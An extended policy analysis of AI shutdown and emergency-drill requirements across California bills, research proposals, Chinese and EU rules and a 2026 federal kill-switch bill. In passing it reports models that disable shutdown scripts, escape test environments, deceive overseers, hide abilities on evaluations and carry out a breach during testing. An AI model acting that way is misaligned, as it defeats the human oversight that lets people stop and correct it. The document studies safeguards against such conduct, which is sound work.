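SB 1047 would have required companies to send the Attorney General redacted versions of the protocol and the audit report, and full versions on request. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including a critical failure of technical controls if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. While a model was in commercial or public use, the chief technology officer or a more senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance describing any "testing or other evaluation performed to support the statement". If a company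 had never tested its shutdown capability, an attentive official might have noticed that the statement described no such test, but would have had no evidence that the capability worked.

Enforcement would mostly have come too late to encourage testing. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. In the absence of an emergency, a developer whose shutdown mechanism did not work might have faced a court order but not this fine.

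The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* presents the lack of detail as a virtue because developers could decide how to perform a shutdown. That is a good argument against prescribing a method, since the right method changes with the technology, but it does little to justify leaving out a required result. A rule could require a developer to stop every copy it controls within an hour, once a year and in front of its auditor, and still let its engineers choose the method.

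### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. But he rejected a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. He also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument in April.

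These are reasons to doubt the bill's threshold, but they have less bearing on the shutdown clause. An analysis of AI trends could help a legislature choose a better threshold than 10^26 operations, but the only way to find out whether a particular company can stop a particular model is to try. If the Governor wanted more evidence before regulating, requiring companies to test shutdowns would have produced some.

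### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three senior academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier AI. Its June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill. It offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", and favoured transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events. None of the principles calls for a shutdown capability. Bommasani and colleagues argued for incident reporting because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. That is an equally good reason to prepare for emergencies.

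Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report's approach. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a much weaker version of the old clause, which would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. The committee stressed that developers without this ability would not have to acquire it. It also proposed annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The law that California enacted on 29 September 2025 includes neither proposal.

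The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its main planning duty on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to a list of topics, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The law does not specify what the response must include. The July draft required the company to describe the steps it would take, whom it would notify and on what timeline.

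The law is more specific about what developers must do after an incident. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses imminent danger, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not have to cover how the developer stopped the model, how long that took, or whether the first attempt failed, although other companies could learn the most from these facts.

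Many near misses would never reach the office, although organisations in most fields use them to find out whether their emergency procedures work. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escapes but harms nobody, the developer must report it only if the model used deception to subvert the company's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

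A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its own framework, including any promise of drills, or makes a materially false statement about following it. But no company has to promise drills, and one that does can withdraw the promise by publishing the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI gave a short public explanation when it removed its yearly drills in 2025, and this would probably have met that standard.

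SB 53 addresses none of the four things a shutdown rule has to settle. It does not define what a developer must be able to stop, or require a demonstration, a rehearsal or a witness. It also omits the requirement that cloud companies be able to cut off a customer. The Office of Emergency Services only has to receive and review reports and, from 2027, publish an anonymised summary each year, although it might seem a natural host for exercises. In November 2026, the Governor brought shutdown back into the state's plans by proposing that companies develop verified protocols for it.

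## Research and safety institutes' calls for emergency exercises

SB 1047 and SB 53 both addressed AI emergencies, but neither required emergency exercises. The clearest calls for them have come from researchers, whose recommendations are not binding. A few explicitly ask for exercises or drills, while others describe in detail how to respond to a loss of control without calling for rehearsals.

### RAND's advice to developers

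Somani and colleagues make the most direct request to the companies. They start with warning signs that researchers have already found in advanced models, such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and then look for weaknesses in detection, escalation and containment.

Detection depends mostly on the developers, who evaluate models before release and monitor them afterwards. Independent evaluators check little of this work, and a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Governments and companies have not agreed which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or which signs would give the best warning. If a model's weights are public, the developer may never see those signs.

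Somani and colleagues found that the companies' safety frameworks lack thresholds for an emergency response and are inconsistent about how risks should be escalated, meaning how a warning should reach someone who can act on it. The researchers consider ordinary cybersecurity tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential for containment but possibly insufficient.

Their call for regular training exercises is part of their recommendations on escalation and is meant to ensure that developers' escalation protocols work. On containment, they recommend that developers prepare rapid and flexible measures and support further research, but they do not mention exercises. A company could therefore follow the advice on exercises by practising who calls whom, without ever sending a command to stop a model. They do not specify how often the exercises should take place or call for an outside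 observer.

An escalation exercise could still be demanding. Suppose a new model does much worse on a hacking test than on closely related tasks. The model might be hiding its ability, or a software bug might have caused the low score. An exercise could give a team this ambiguous result and measure whether, and how quickly, it reaches someone with the authority to pause the model.

Developers could already practise at least one part of containment, which is stopping a model that does not resist. This requires no new science, and OpenAI's Control Room already does it across the company's research infrastructure. Starting with escalation still makes some sense, because nobody can rehearse a containment method that researchers have yet to invent.

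### Drills for the government

Wasil and colleagues wrote a year before the RAND report, mainly for the US federal government. They adapted scenario analysis, a planning technique common in national security. They considered a loss of control, a foreign state stealing a model's weights, and terrorists or other users getting help with biological weapons from a published model. For each threat, they described a plausible course of events but did not claim to predict it. They then listed ways the government could detect and respond to the threat, and looked for gaps.

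Their loss-of-control scenario could almost serve as the script for an exercise. A developer's AI assistant is speeding up research about tenfold, and evaluations suggest it is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. The safety team asks for a slowdown or a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear a less careful competitor will build the same thing. Some employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact. Earlier versions of the assistant designed most of the security that keeps it contained.

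A developer that rehearsed this scenario would have to find out whether anyone can stop the model if the chief executive refuses to, and whether the shutdown command depends on software that the model helped write. An ordinary drill might miss both questions. If the command does depend on such software, a successful drill would be less reassuring, because the model might have left itself a way around the command.

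Wasil and colleagues propose that, in the first 48 hours, the government halt the model's development, secure its weights and bring together experts on AI and national security. They recommend regular drills to test the technical and organisational mechanisms for escalation and response, train staff and expose weak points, after which officials would revise their plans. Because the response begins with halting a model, these drills could include a shutdown and so go further than RAND's escalation exercises.

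But the drills are mainly for government staff, and Wasil and colleagues do not say what part the developer would play. They want the government's emergency plans to list contacts at AI companies and computing providers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on China, proposes regular tabletop simulations that would include companies and computing providers as well as government agencies.

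Wasil and colleagues would start the drills once the plans and response systems are in place. That order suits drills that test a finished procedure, but waiting could delay them by years, and a tabletop exercise can help people write the plan. The government also has trouble practising for more familiar disasters. FEMA's 2023 preparedness report, which Wasil and colleagues cite, lists exercises among seven areas with significant gaps.

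### Response plans without drills

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, devotes most of its practical advice to limiting what an AI system can do in the first place, rather than to emergency response. These limits cover where an organisation uses the system, what resources the system can reach and what it has permission to do. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to wear these limits down. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong.

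Their short list of minimum measures for that situation includes "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans" but not drills, and they leave a full account of the measures to later work. But a company can hardly know that its plan is easy to enact without trying it.

Two of their arguments also support rehearsal, although they do not use them that way. They point out that a system's risks change whenever its abilities, permissions or surroundings change. If so, a shutdown test from last spring is weak evidence about a model that has since gained access to the company's code and cloud accounts. Repeating the test after each such change would make more sense than waiting for the end of the year.

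Stix and colleagues' other argument concerns "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended, as distinct from misalignment, in which its goals differ from what people intended. They expect malfunctions to occur occasionally even if researchers solve misalignment. A malfunction doesn't make a model particularly likely to resist shutdown, so a drill on a model that doesn't resist is realistic practice for this kind of emergency.

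Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control and recommends a different response to each. For accidental loss of control, such as when many AI agents interact too quickly for people to keep up, he recommends circuit breakers. These automatically interrupt the process and allow a quick restart, like those stock exchanges use when prices crash. For adversarial loss of control, in which the system actively works against its operators, he prefers a series of increasingly severe steps. People at progressively higher levels must authorise these steps and keep them in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

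He also sorts the measures by how disruptive they are. Class 0 covers anything up to closing a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network, and Class 2 extends to power supplies and could harm billions of people. Gruetzemacher thinks that without major new regulation, only the developers are likely to be able to stop an adversarial incident while it is still in Class 0. He therefore wants each developer to have its own incident framework, with reporting procedures and internal circuit breakers, but he does not ask them to hold drills.

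This omission is surprising because so much of his framework depends on developers acting early. A circuit breaker must detect the right danger, stop the right processes and, if it fails, leave the system disconnected. The escalating steps depend on people knowing what they may authorise. A developer could check all of this in advance at far lower cost than any Class 1 measure.

Gruetzemacher covers what happens after a shutdown more thoroughly than the other researchers. If operators lift the restrictions before removing the threat, it may return, perhaps through hidden copies of the model that start running again. He suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. A shutdown exercise that ends once the systems are off would not test this stage, so staff should also have to show how they would decide that a restart is safe.

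### Exercises as part of AI security

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) approach the subject from cybersecurity in *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, held an expert workshop, and had the participants rank possible projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, so the participants seem to have considered them cheap and useful more than decisive.

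In one of their suggested projects, Gekker and colleagues propose that governments run pilot programmes to test security rules for frontier AI, with "incident reporting and breach exercises" among the examples. Because companies would take part under a government programme, the exercises would involve some party outside the company. The proposal includes no schedule or description of what would happen in an exercise.

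A breach exercise normally starts with a human attacker breaking in, perhaps to steal model weights, and the company might not have to stop a model. But another project, ranked fifth on the cost-effectiveness list, is to study how an AI system could attack the infrastructure that hosts it. In a breach exercise based on that scenario, the intruder would be the company's own model, and the obvious response would be to stop it.

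Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to frontier developers. They disclose that several of the recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias. The advice is still worth considering because companies that sell testing know a good deal about how defences fail, but the conflict of interest is a reason to look for support elsewhere before requiring developers to buy such services.

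| Source | Who would practise | What they would practise | How often | Outsider present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | AI developers | Escalation protocols | "Regular" | None specified |
| Wasil and colleagues | Mainly government staff | Escalation and response | "Regular" | None specified |
| Gekker and colleagues | AI companies in government pilots | Incident reporting and response to breaches | Not specified | Government, as organiser of the pilot |
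| Stix and colleagues | No exercise among the minimum measures | Emergency plans only | – | – |
| Gruetzemacher | No exercise | Incident frameworks and circuit breakers only | – | – |

None of these proposals asks a developer to stop a real model on a schedule in front of a witness.

### Safety institutes and scientific panels

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, has helped run exercises for officials, though not for developers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions that the institute developed with RAND Europe and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Senior policymakers took part in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

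In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a simulated crisis. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials first had to decide what to do about the model and its developer. In the second round, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safety restrictions. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use, because no single company could switch the new model off.

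The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They had no reliable way to assess the model independently, so they relied on what the developer chose to tell them. The state had also funded and promoted FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. A real government might delay a shutdown order for the same reason, even if the company could carry it out in seconds, and a technical drill would not reveal this problem.

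The priorities from the sessions include agreed thresholds, independent technical expertise and a better flow of information from developers, but not shutdown drills at AI companies. Because the developer was fictional and the officials played politicians, the sessions could not have tested whether a company can stop its model.

The researchers who call for exercises have not asked the institutes to run them either. Wasil and colleagues suggested that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could regularly interview developers' employees. They also hoped its model testing would detect dangerous abilities, but noted that companies gave it access only voluntarily. Somani and colleagues recommended a role for safety institutes in coordination and safety research. Neither proposal includes having an institute observe a company's drills, though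 one that already tests the company's models would be well placed to do so.

International scientific panels have contributed definitions more than procedures. The International AI Safety Report summarises the science for policymakers without recommending policies, and it does not call for drills. Its 2026 edition, as quoted by Gruetzemacher, defines a loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, used a similar definition in 2025, which according to Stix and colleagues required that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

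These definitions matter for exercises because they exclude any incident that a developer can easily stop. Under them, a company that shuts down a misbehaving model within a minute has prevented a loss of control, not responded to one. RAND's broader definition covers failures of human oversight whether or not control is hard to regain. A law that used the narrower definitions to decide what companies must rehearse would cover the emergencies in which a shutdown is least likely to work and omit the ordinary cases in which a quick shutdown would help most.

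Gruetzemacher's own framework has this difficulty, because he adopts the narrow definition but includes in Class 0 incidents that developers can "trivially" stop without outside help. The classes are more useful than the definition for planning exercises, because they show which incidents a company could handle alone and when it would need the government.

### What the American exercises produced

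The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the June 2024 exercise at Microsoft's offices. In its announcement, CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. CISA named 13 participating companies, including Palantir and Scale AI, and five government bodies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency. It did not name Anthropic or Google, but its list did not cover every firm that attended.

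The exercise simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Its aims, listed on CISA's web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, include finding weaknesses in the AI incident response plans of industry and government, and assessing what both need in order to share information and work together. The scenario is now also available on the page.

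Participants in the exercise told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system would require a different playbook from an ordinary hack. CISA was already preparing one and used the exercise to help develop it, which shows that a tabletop can be useful before a plan is finished. The agency held a second exercise later in 2024, planned for companies that build AI into critical infrastructure, and published the playbook in January 2025.

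The blogger josephtlucas, in *Thoughts*, praised how CISA ran the first exercise and wanted more of them, but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem. The post recommends identifying the specific information each organisation lacks, since that would show what could motivate it to cooperate. The same advice would improve an exercise about shutting down a model. It is hard to test in an afternoon whether the developer and the cloud company can work together, but easier to find out whether the cloud company's night engineer can identify the machines running the model, and whose word she would accept before turning them off.

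The first exercise was a tabletop, so it did not test the shutdown itself and could not have revealed a broken command or a missing permission. It also focused on security incidents, in which the AI system is usually the target. When a model causes the incident by itself, staff face different problems, such as whether they can trust the model's own logs or use AI tools from the same company to investigate.

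CISA's announcement, published the day after the exercise, includes comments from participants who were glad to have taken part, but no findings. The agency publishes fuller accounts of some exercises, such as *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), an after-action report on a large cyber exercise. A comparable report on an AI shutdown exercise would be more useful to other developers than a list of attendees, even if the company had to remove some security details.

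RAND has also run exercises on a more extreme scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", in which participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a government response. Repeating a scenario with different groups is good practice because a problem that occurs in every group, such as a long argument about who is in charge, is probably a fault in the system rather than in the participants. Developers could likewise repeat exercises with their night and weekend shifts.

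### How much the evidence supports

The best-supported finding is that people lack agreed thresholds for an AI emergency. Somani and colleagues identified this gap in 2025, and officials in the three European sessions lost time because of it a year later. The two results are not fully independent, because Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria worked on both reports and the exercise designers chose a scenario in which the threshold was unclear. Still, the sessions show that the gap can slow experienced policymakers, which a review of documents could not have shown.

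Much of the rest is analogy. Wasil and colleagues draw on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, and Gruetzemacher draws on financial markets, power grids, nuclear reactors and Cold War strategy. The comparisons are fairly convincing where they concern people. Like hospitals and power companies, AI companies have managers who go on holiday and staff who are unsure of their authority, and practice should help for the same reasons.

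The technical comparisons are weaker. Unlike a falling stock market during a trading halt, a misaligned AI system might try to get around a shutdown. For this reason, Gruetzemacher mostly reserves circuit breakers for accidental incidents. Experience from other industries is therefore better evidence that practice helps with malfunctions and human confusion than that it would help against a model that resists shutdown.

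There is also little evidence on how often companies should practise. Somani et al. and Wasil et al. both recommend "regular" exercises, which could mean yearly or monthly. The European report covers one session in each country, so it cannot show whether the officials would have done better a second time or how soon they would have forgotten what they learned. A developer could begin to collect this evidence by repeating an exercise every few months and recording how long each step took.

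The gaps weaken the case for some exercises more than others. A tabletop on escalation takes a few hours of senior people's time, and existing sessions have exposed problems worth fixing, so the evidence is good enough to justify requiring one. A live shutdown is far more burdensome, and none of these researchers has reported on one at a frontier developer. The case for it rests mainly on the engineering argument that a mechanism nobody uses may fail without anyone noticing. That argument justifies starting with a single internal service, where a failed or clumsy shutdown would do little damage, before asking a company to interrupt a product that millions of people use.

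## Emergency plans and drills in Chinese and European rules

China and the European Union already require some organisations by law to hold emergency exercises. Most of these duties come from general rules on disasters and cybersecurity. Their rules for AI models are mainly about assessing risks, reporting incidents and restricting dangerous services.

### How AI entered China's emergency planning

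In February 2025 China's leadership issued a new National Emergency Response Plan (reprinted in Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). Under the plan, authorities are to monitor many hazards, including AI security, earthquakes, animal diseases and unusual financial movements. Two months later, as Zhang and colleagues recount, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China needed monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

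China's emergency plan divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order, and does not list AI under any of them. Officials would probably treat an AI emergency as a cybersecurity or information security incident, which the plan counts as an accident and assigns to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Zhang and colleagues overstate what the plan does when they conclude that China classifies AI incidents alongside natural disasters.

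The plan requires national command bodies and the departments that draft emergency plans to schedule drills and hold them regularly, and it requires local authorities to organise their own. It provides for sanctions against those who fail to do so. The drill clause applies to the government and does not mention companies, although a company at the centre of an emergency must contain it immediately and report it truthfully.

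A company could still receive an order it has never practised carrying out. The plan allows authorities to suspend business and production during the warning period before an expected emergency, where the law permits. If officials used this power against an AI service, the developer might have to stop a model before it had done any harm.

### What China advises AI companies to do

The AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. The second version suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

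The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), calls for a system of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response that keeps AI under human control. It also cites industry reports of models that avoided shutdown by changing or disabling the shutdown script, and of others that broke out of test environments and entered real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to interrupt a model. This is a good reason for shutdown exercises to test the model as well as the staff who operate it.

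The framework is guidance, so a developer can ignore it without breaking the law. Regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, the law professor Wen Yuheng said in an interview published in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped to draft the framework, described a combination of self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. A regulator's spot check of a working shutdown would be a witnessed demonstration, but Li was talking about safety assessments in general.

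TC260 gives more practical advice in a separate guide to emergency response for generative AI services, adopted in September 2025. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the social enterprise Concordia AI, providers should prepare by setting up response teams and escalation procedures and by holding training and drills. They should monitor their models in real time and sort any incident into one of four levels of severity. They should then contain the incident, for example by suspending the service, report it to regulators, and review their response afterwards.

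This guide comes closer than any other Chinese document written for AI to recommending that developers rehearse a shutdown. A company that followed it might practise taking its public service offline. But the guide is voluntary, and the incidents it covers are mostly harmful content, data leaks and attacks on models. According to Concordia AI, it does not mention loss of control, so a company could follow it and never rehearse stopping a model that was acting on its own.

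SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), a national standard on basic security for generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe it as directing developers to have plans for managing security emergencies. The standard is officially "recommended", but it sets out concrete criteria for a security assessment required by the Interim Measures of 2023, which are binding. Under those measures, providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass the assessment. The standard therefore probably works much like a rule for a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China.

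The translators of CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) doubt that officials can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry. The registration system covers only public services, so it would not apply to a model that a company used solely for its own research.

### The binding drill duty in China's Cybersecurity Law

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires every network operator, which includes any company running an online service, to have an emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents and activate it when one occurs. Operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure could seriously harm national security or public welfare, must also hold regular drills. The law directs the Cyberspace Administration of China to coordinate drills for these operators, so its officials may well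 attend.

A frontier developer in China is a network operator, so it must have an emergency plan. It must hold drills only if the authorities have designated some of its systems as critical, which seems more likely for a company with a large cloud business than for a laboratory that only trains models.

Legislators added an article on AI to the law in October 2025, under which the state will support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI points out that the article creates no new duties for developers. The drills therefore remain cybersecurity drills, which usually cover intruders, outages and stolen data. A model that attacked its host's network would fit such a drill, but one that caused harm using only the access it had been given might not.

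Chinese officials faced a small version of that problem in early 2026, when an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important business data. Zhang and colleagues report that regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and that an industry alliance advised organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down if they found any. Users ran their own copies, so they had to shut the agent down themselves, and a drill duty that applied only to developers would not have prepared them to do so.

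### The proposal to use capability thresholds

Zhang and colleagues want China to fill these gaps with frontier safety policies like those Western developers have published. They fit the policies into the four phases of Chinese emergency law, relying mainly on capability thresholds in the first two.

During prevention and preparedness, a developer would define levels of dangerous ability, for example in hacking or biology, and commit to safeguards for each level. During monitoring and early warning, it would test its models at set intervals to see how close they were to the next level, which Zhang and colleagues compare to earthquake monitoring. If a model reached that level, the developer would already have decided how to respond.

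In the response phase, the developer could suspend public and internal access to a dangerous model, while computing providers cut off the hardware it needed to spread. Including internal access improves on rules that cover only public services.

Zhang and colleagues place the exercises in the last phase, recovery and reconstruction. They suggest that AI companies, computing providers and government agencies run regular tabletop simulations of past incidents and near misses, so that staff remember the procedures and the lessons. They do not suggest how often to run the simulations or ask regulators to make them compulsory, although they want regulators to require safety policies and tests for catastrophic risks, possibly as conditions for registering a model.

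This order reflects the priorities of Zhang and colleagues, who write that they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. But a building needs both, and people practise using the fire escape before the first fire. If exercises only replay past incidents, a company that has had none may postpone them, and participants will already know the outcome. Zhang and colleagues treat the four phases as a loop, so it would be easy to move the simulations into the first phase and add invented scenarios.

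Zhang and colleagues' thresholds could also help decide when a company should rehearse. A developer whose model crossed one could be required to demonstrate a shutdown before continuing to train or deploy it. The researchers do not propose this, but it would require little beyond the tests they already recommend.

The plan depends on honest testing, but Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. They also acknowledge that companies supervising themselves may underreport problems and that government rules may become rigid.

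### What the European Union requires after an incident

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, and protect them against cyberattacks. They must also track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the authorities without undue delay.

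These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies another way. The code's safety chapter sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A model copying its own weights out of the company counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report early.

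The Code also requires signatories to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead with it. If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must take measures that can include restricting the model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission request any of these steps. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

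Withdrawal, a remedy borrowed from product safety law, differs from a full shutdown as SB 1047 defines it. A company could withdraw a model from the European market and still run it for American customers or its own researchers. Neither the Code's reporting deadlines nor Article 93 sets a time by which the company must stop running the model.

### Whether Europe requires an exercise

Neither Article 55 nor the Code's list of ten safety and security commitments requires providers to rehearse their response to an incident. They require a good deal of testing, but of how dangerous a model is and how well the company protects it. A provider could meet every reporting deadline without ever having practiced withdrawing a model.

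The Code gives companies a reason to test a shutdown voluntarily. Every signatory must assess four risks, including loss of control, which covers people's inability to shut a model down reliably. A recent, successful test would be useful evidence in that assessment. If a company had never tested a shutdown, the Commission could reasonably ask why it was confident that it could stop its model.

As in China, cybersecurity law imposes a clearer duty to practise. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, a Commission regulation of October 2024 requires certain digital companies, including cloud and data-centre providers, to test their incident response procedures at planned intervals. Google and Microsoft have this duty for their cloud businesses. A developer that rents all its computers from a cloud provider may not have it, although the provider would.

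| Rule | Binding on a frontier developer? | What must be stoppable | Must it demonstrate the stop? | Rehearsal | Outsider's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's National Emergency Response Plan | Containment and reporting only | No AI system named | No | Regular, by authorities | Authorities run the drills |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Yes, but drills only for critical infrastructure | No AI system named | No | Regular, for critical operators | CAC coordinates some drills |
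| TC260's emergency guide | No | The public service, if suspension is necessary | No | Advised | Regulators receive incident reports |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is; the Code is voluntary | Availability on the EU market | No | None | Commission can evaluate models |
| EU rules under NIS2 | Only if it is also a covered digital company | No AI system named | No | Response tests at planned intervals | National authorities supervise |

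### Why a cybersecurity drill is a poor substitute

The drills that general law already requires would give developers some of the practice they need for an AI emergency, such as waking the right people, keeping records and notifying the authorities on time. Regulators know how to supervise these drills, and many large technology companies have staff who run them.

But many of these drills are meant to restore services, which is the opposite of a shutdown. When a data centre fails, a cloud company wants to move its customers' services to other machines and get them running again as quickly as possible. Automatic recovery can undo an emergency shutdown, so the more often a company practises recovering from outages, the harder its systems might be to keep shut down.

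Regulators could add model shutdowns to existing drills without creating a new system. The Cyberspace Administration of China could include one among the scenarios for critical operators, and European authorities could ask cloud providers to test one alongside the outages they usually rehearse. Staff would have to identify every machine running a particular model, stop the model, and prevent recovery software from restarting it. This would cover the cloud company's part of a shutdown, but a developer outside these laws would still have no duty to take part.

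## The AI Kill Switch Act and other federal bills of 2026

No federal law requires American AI developers to be able to stop their own models. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to create that duty. The bill deals with shutdown more directly than the broader bills other members have proposed, which would have outsiders check frontier models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

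### What prompted the bill

A few days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had carried out during internal testing. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

The incident may have sped up the bill more than it changed its contents. The text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, so the drafters had probably finished most of it before the disclosure.

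The sponsors also had in mind the June export control directive against Anthropic, which officials issued because they thought the safeguards on its two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu called the directive a blunt trade instrument and said the government had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, objected that officials had improvised, relying on doubtful legal authority and giving the company no due process, and it wanted Congress to fix this soon. It took no position on whether the decision was wise.

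### Which companies and models it covers

The House bill would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of CISA, which ran the 2024 tabletop exercises on AI security. It would cover AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a programming interface, hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

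A laboratory with no products would therefore be exempt, however capable its models are. But once a company qualifies through one product, its duties seem to extend to every system it has above the cost threshold, including unreleased ones.

The bill is less clear about copies outside the developer's own data centres. A cloud company that sells access to another firm's model could qualify as a covered entity, since the definition covers whoever operates a system as well as whoever trained it. But the duties apply to the technology "of such covered entity", so the company could argue that the model belongs to someone else. A developer that only publishes its weights for download might also be exempt, because a download isn't much like a hosted service.

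The Secretary could settle some of these questions. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after, the department must update its definitions of the covered companies and technology. It must consider, among other things, what the systems can do, how developers make the weights available, and the burden on small businesses.

### What a company would have to be able to do

The department would also have 90 days to issue rules requiring four capabilities: stopping inference, cutting off user access, suspending risky accounts and shutting the system down. The bill does not define shutting down, but since it lists this separately from stopping inference, the term presumably means something more, such as disconnecting the machines or preventing a restart. SB 1047 had a definition, though it left some points unclear. CISA would have to write one before anyone could judge whether a shutdown had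 succeeded.

The list does not name training runs either. The bill applies to systems "developed" with more than $100 million of computing power, which suggests that it covers a model only after much of its training is over. The "stop inference" item would cover reinforcement learning, since the model produces outputs during that stage. But there may be no inference to stop in the earlier and usually longer stage, when a model learns to predict text, so a company could comply with all four items and still have no quick way to end a training run at that stage.

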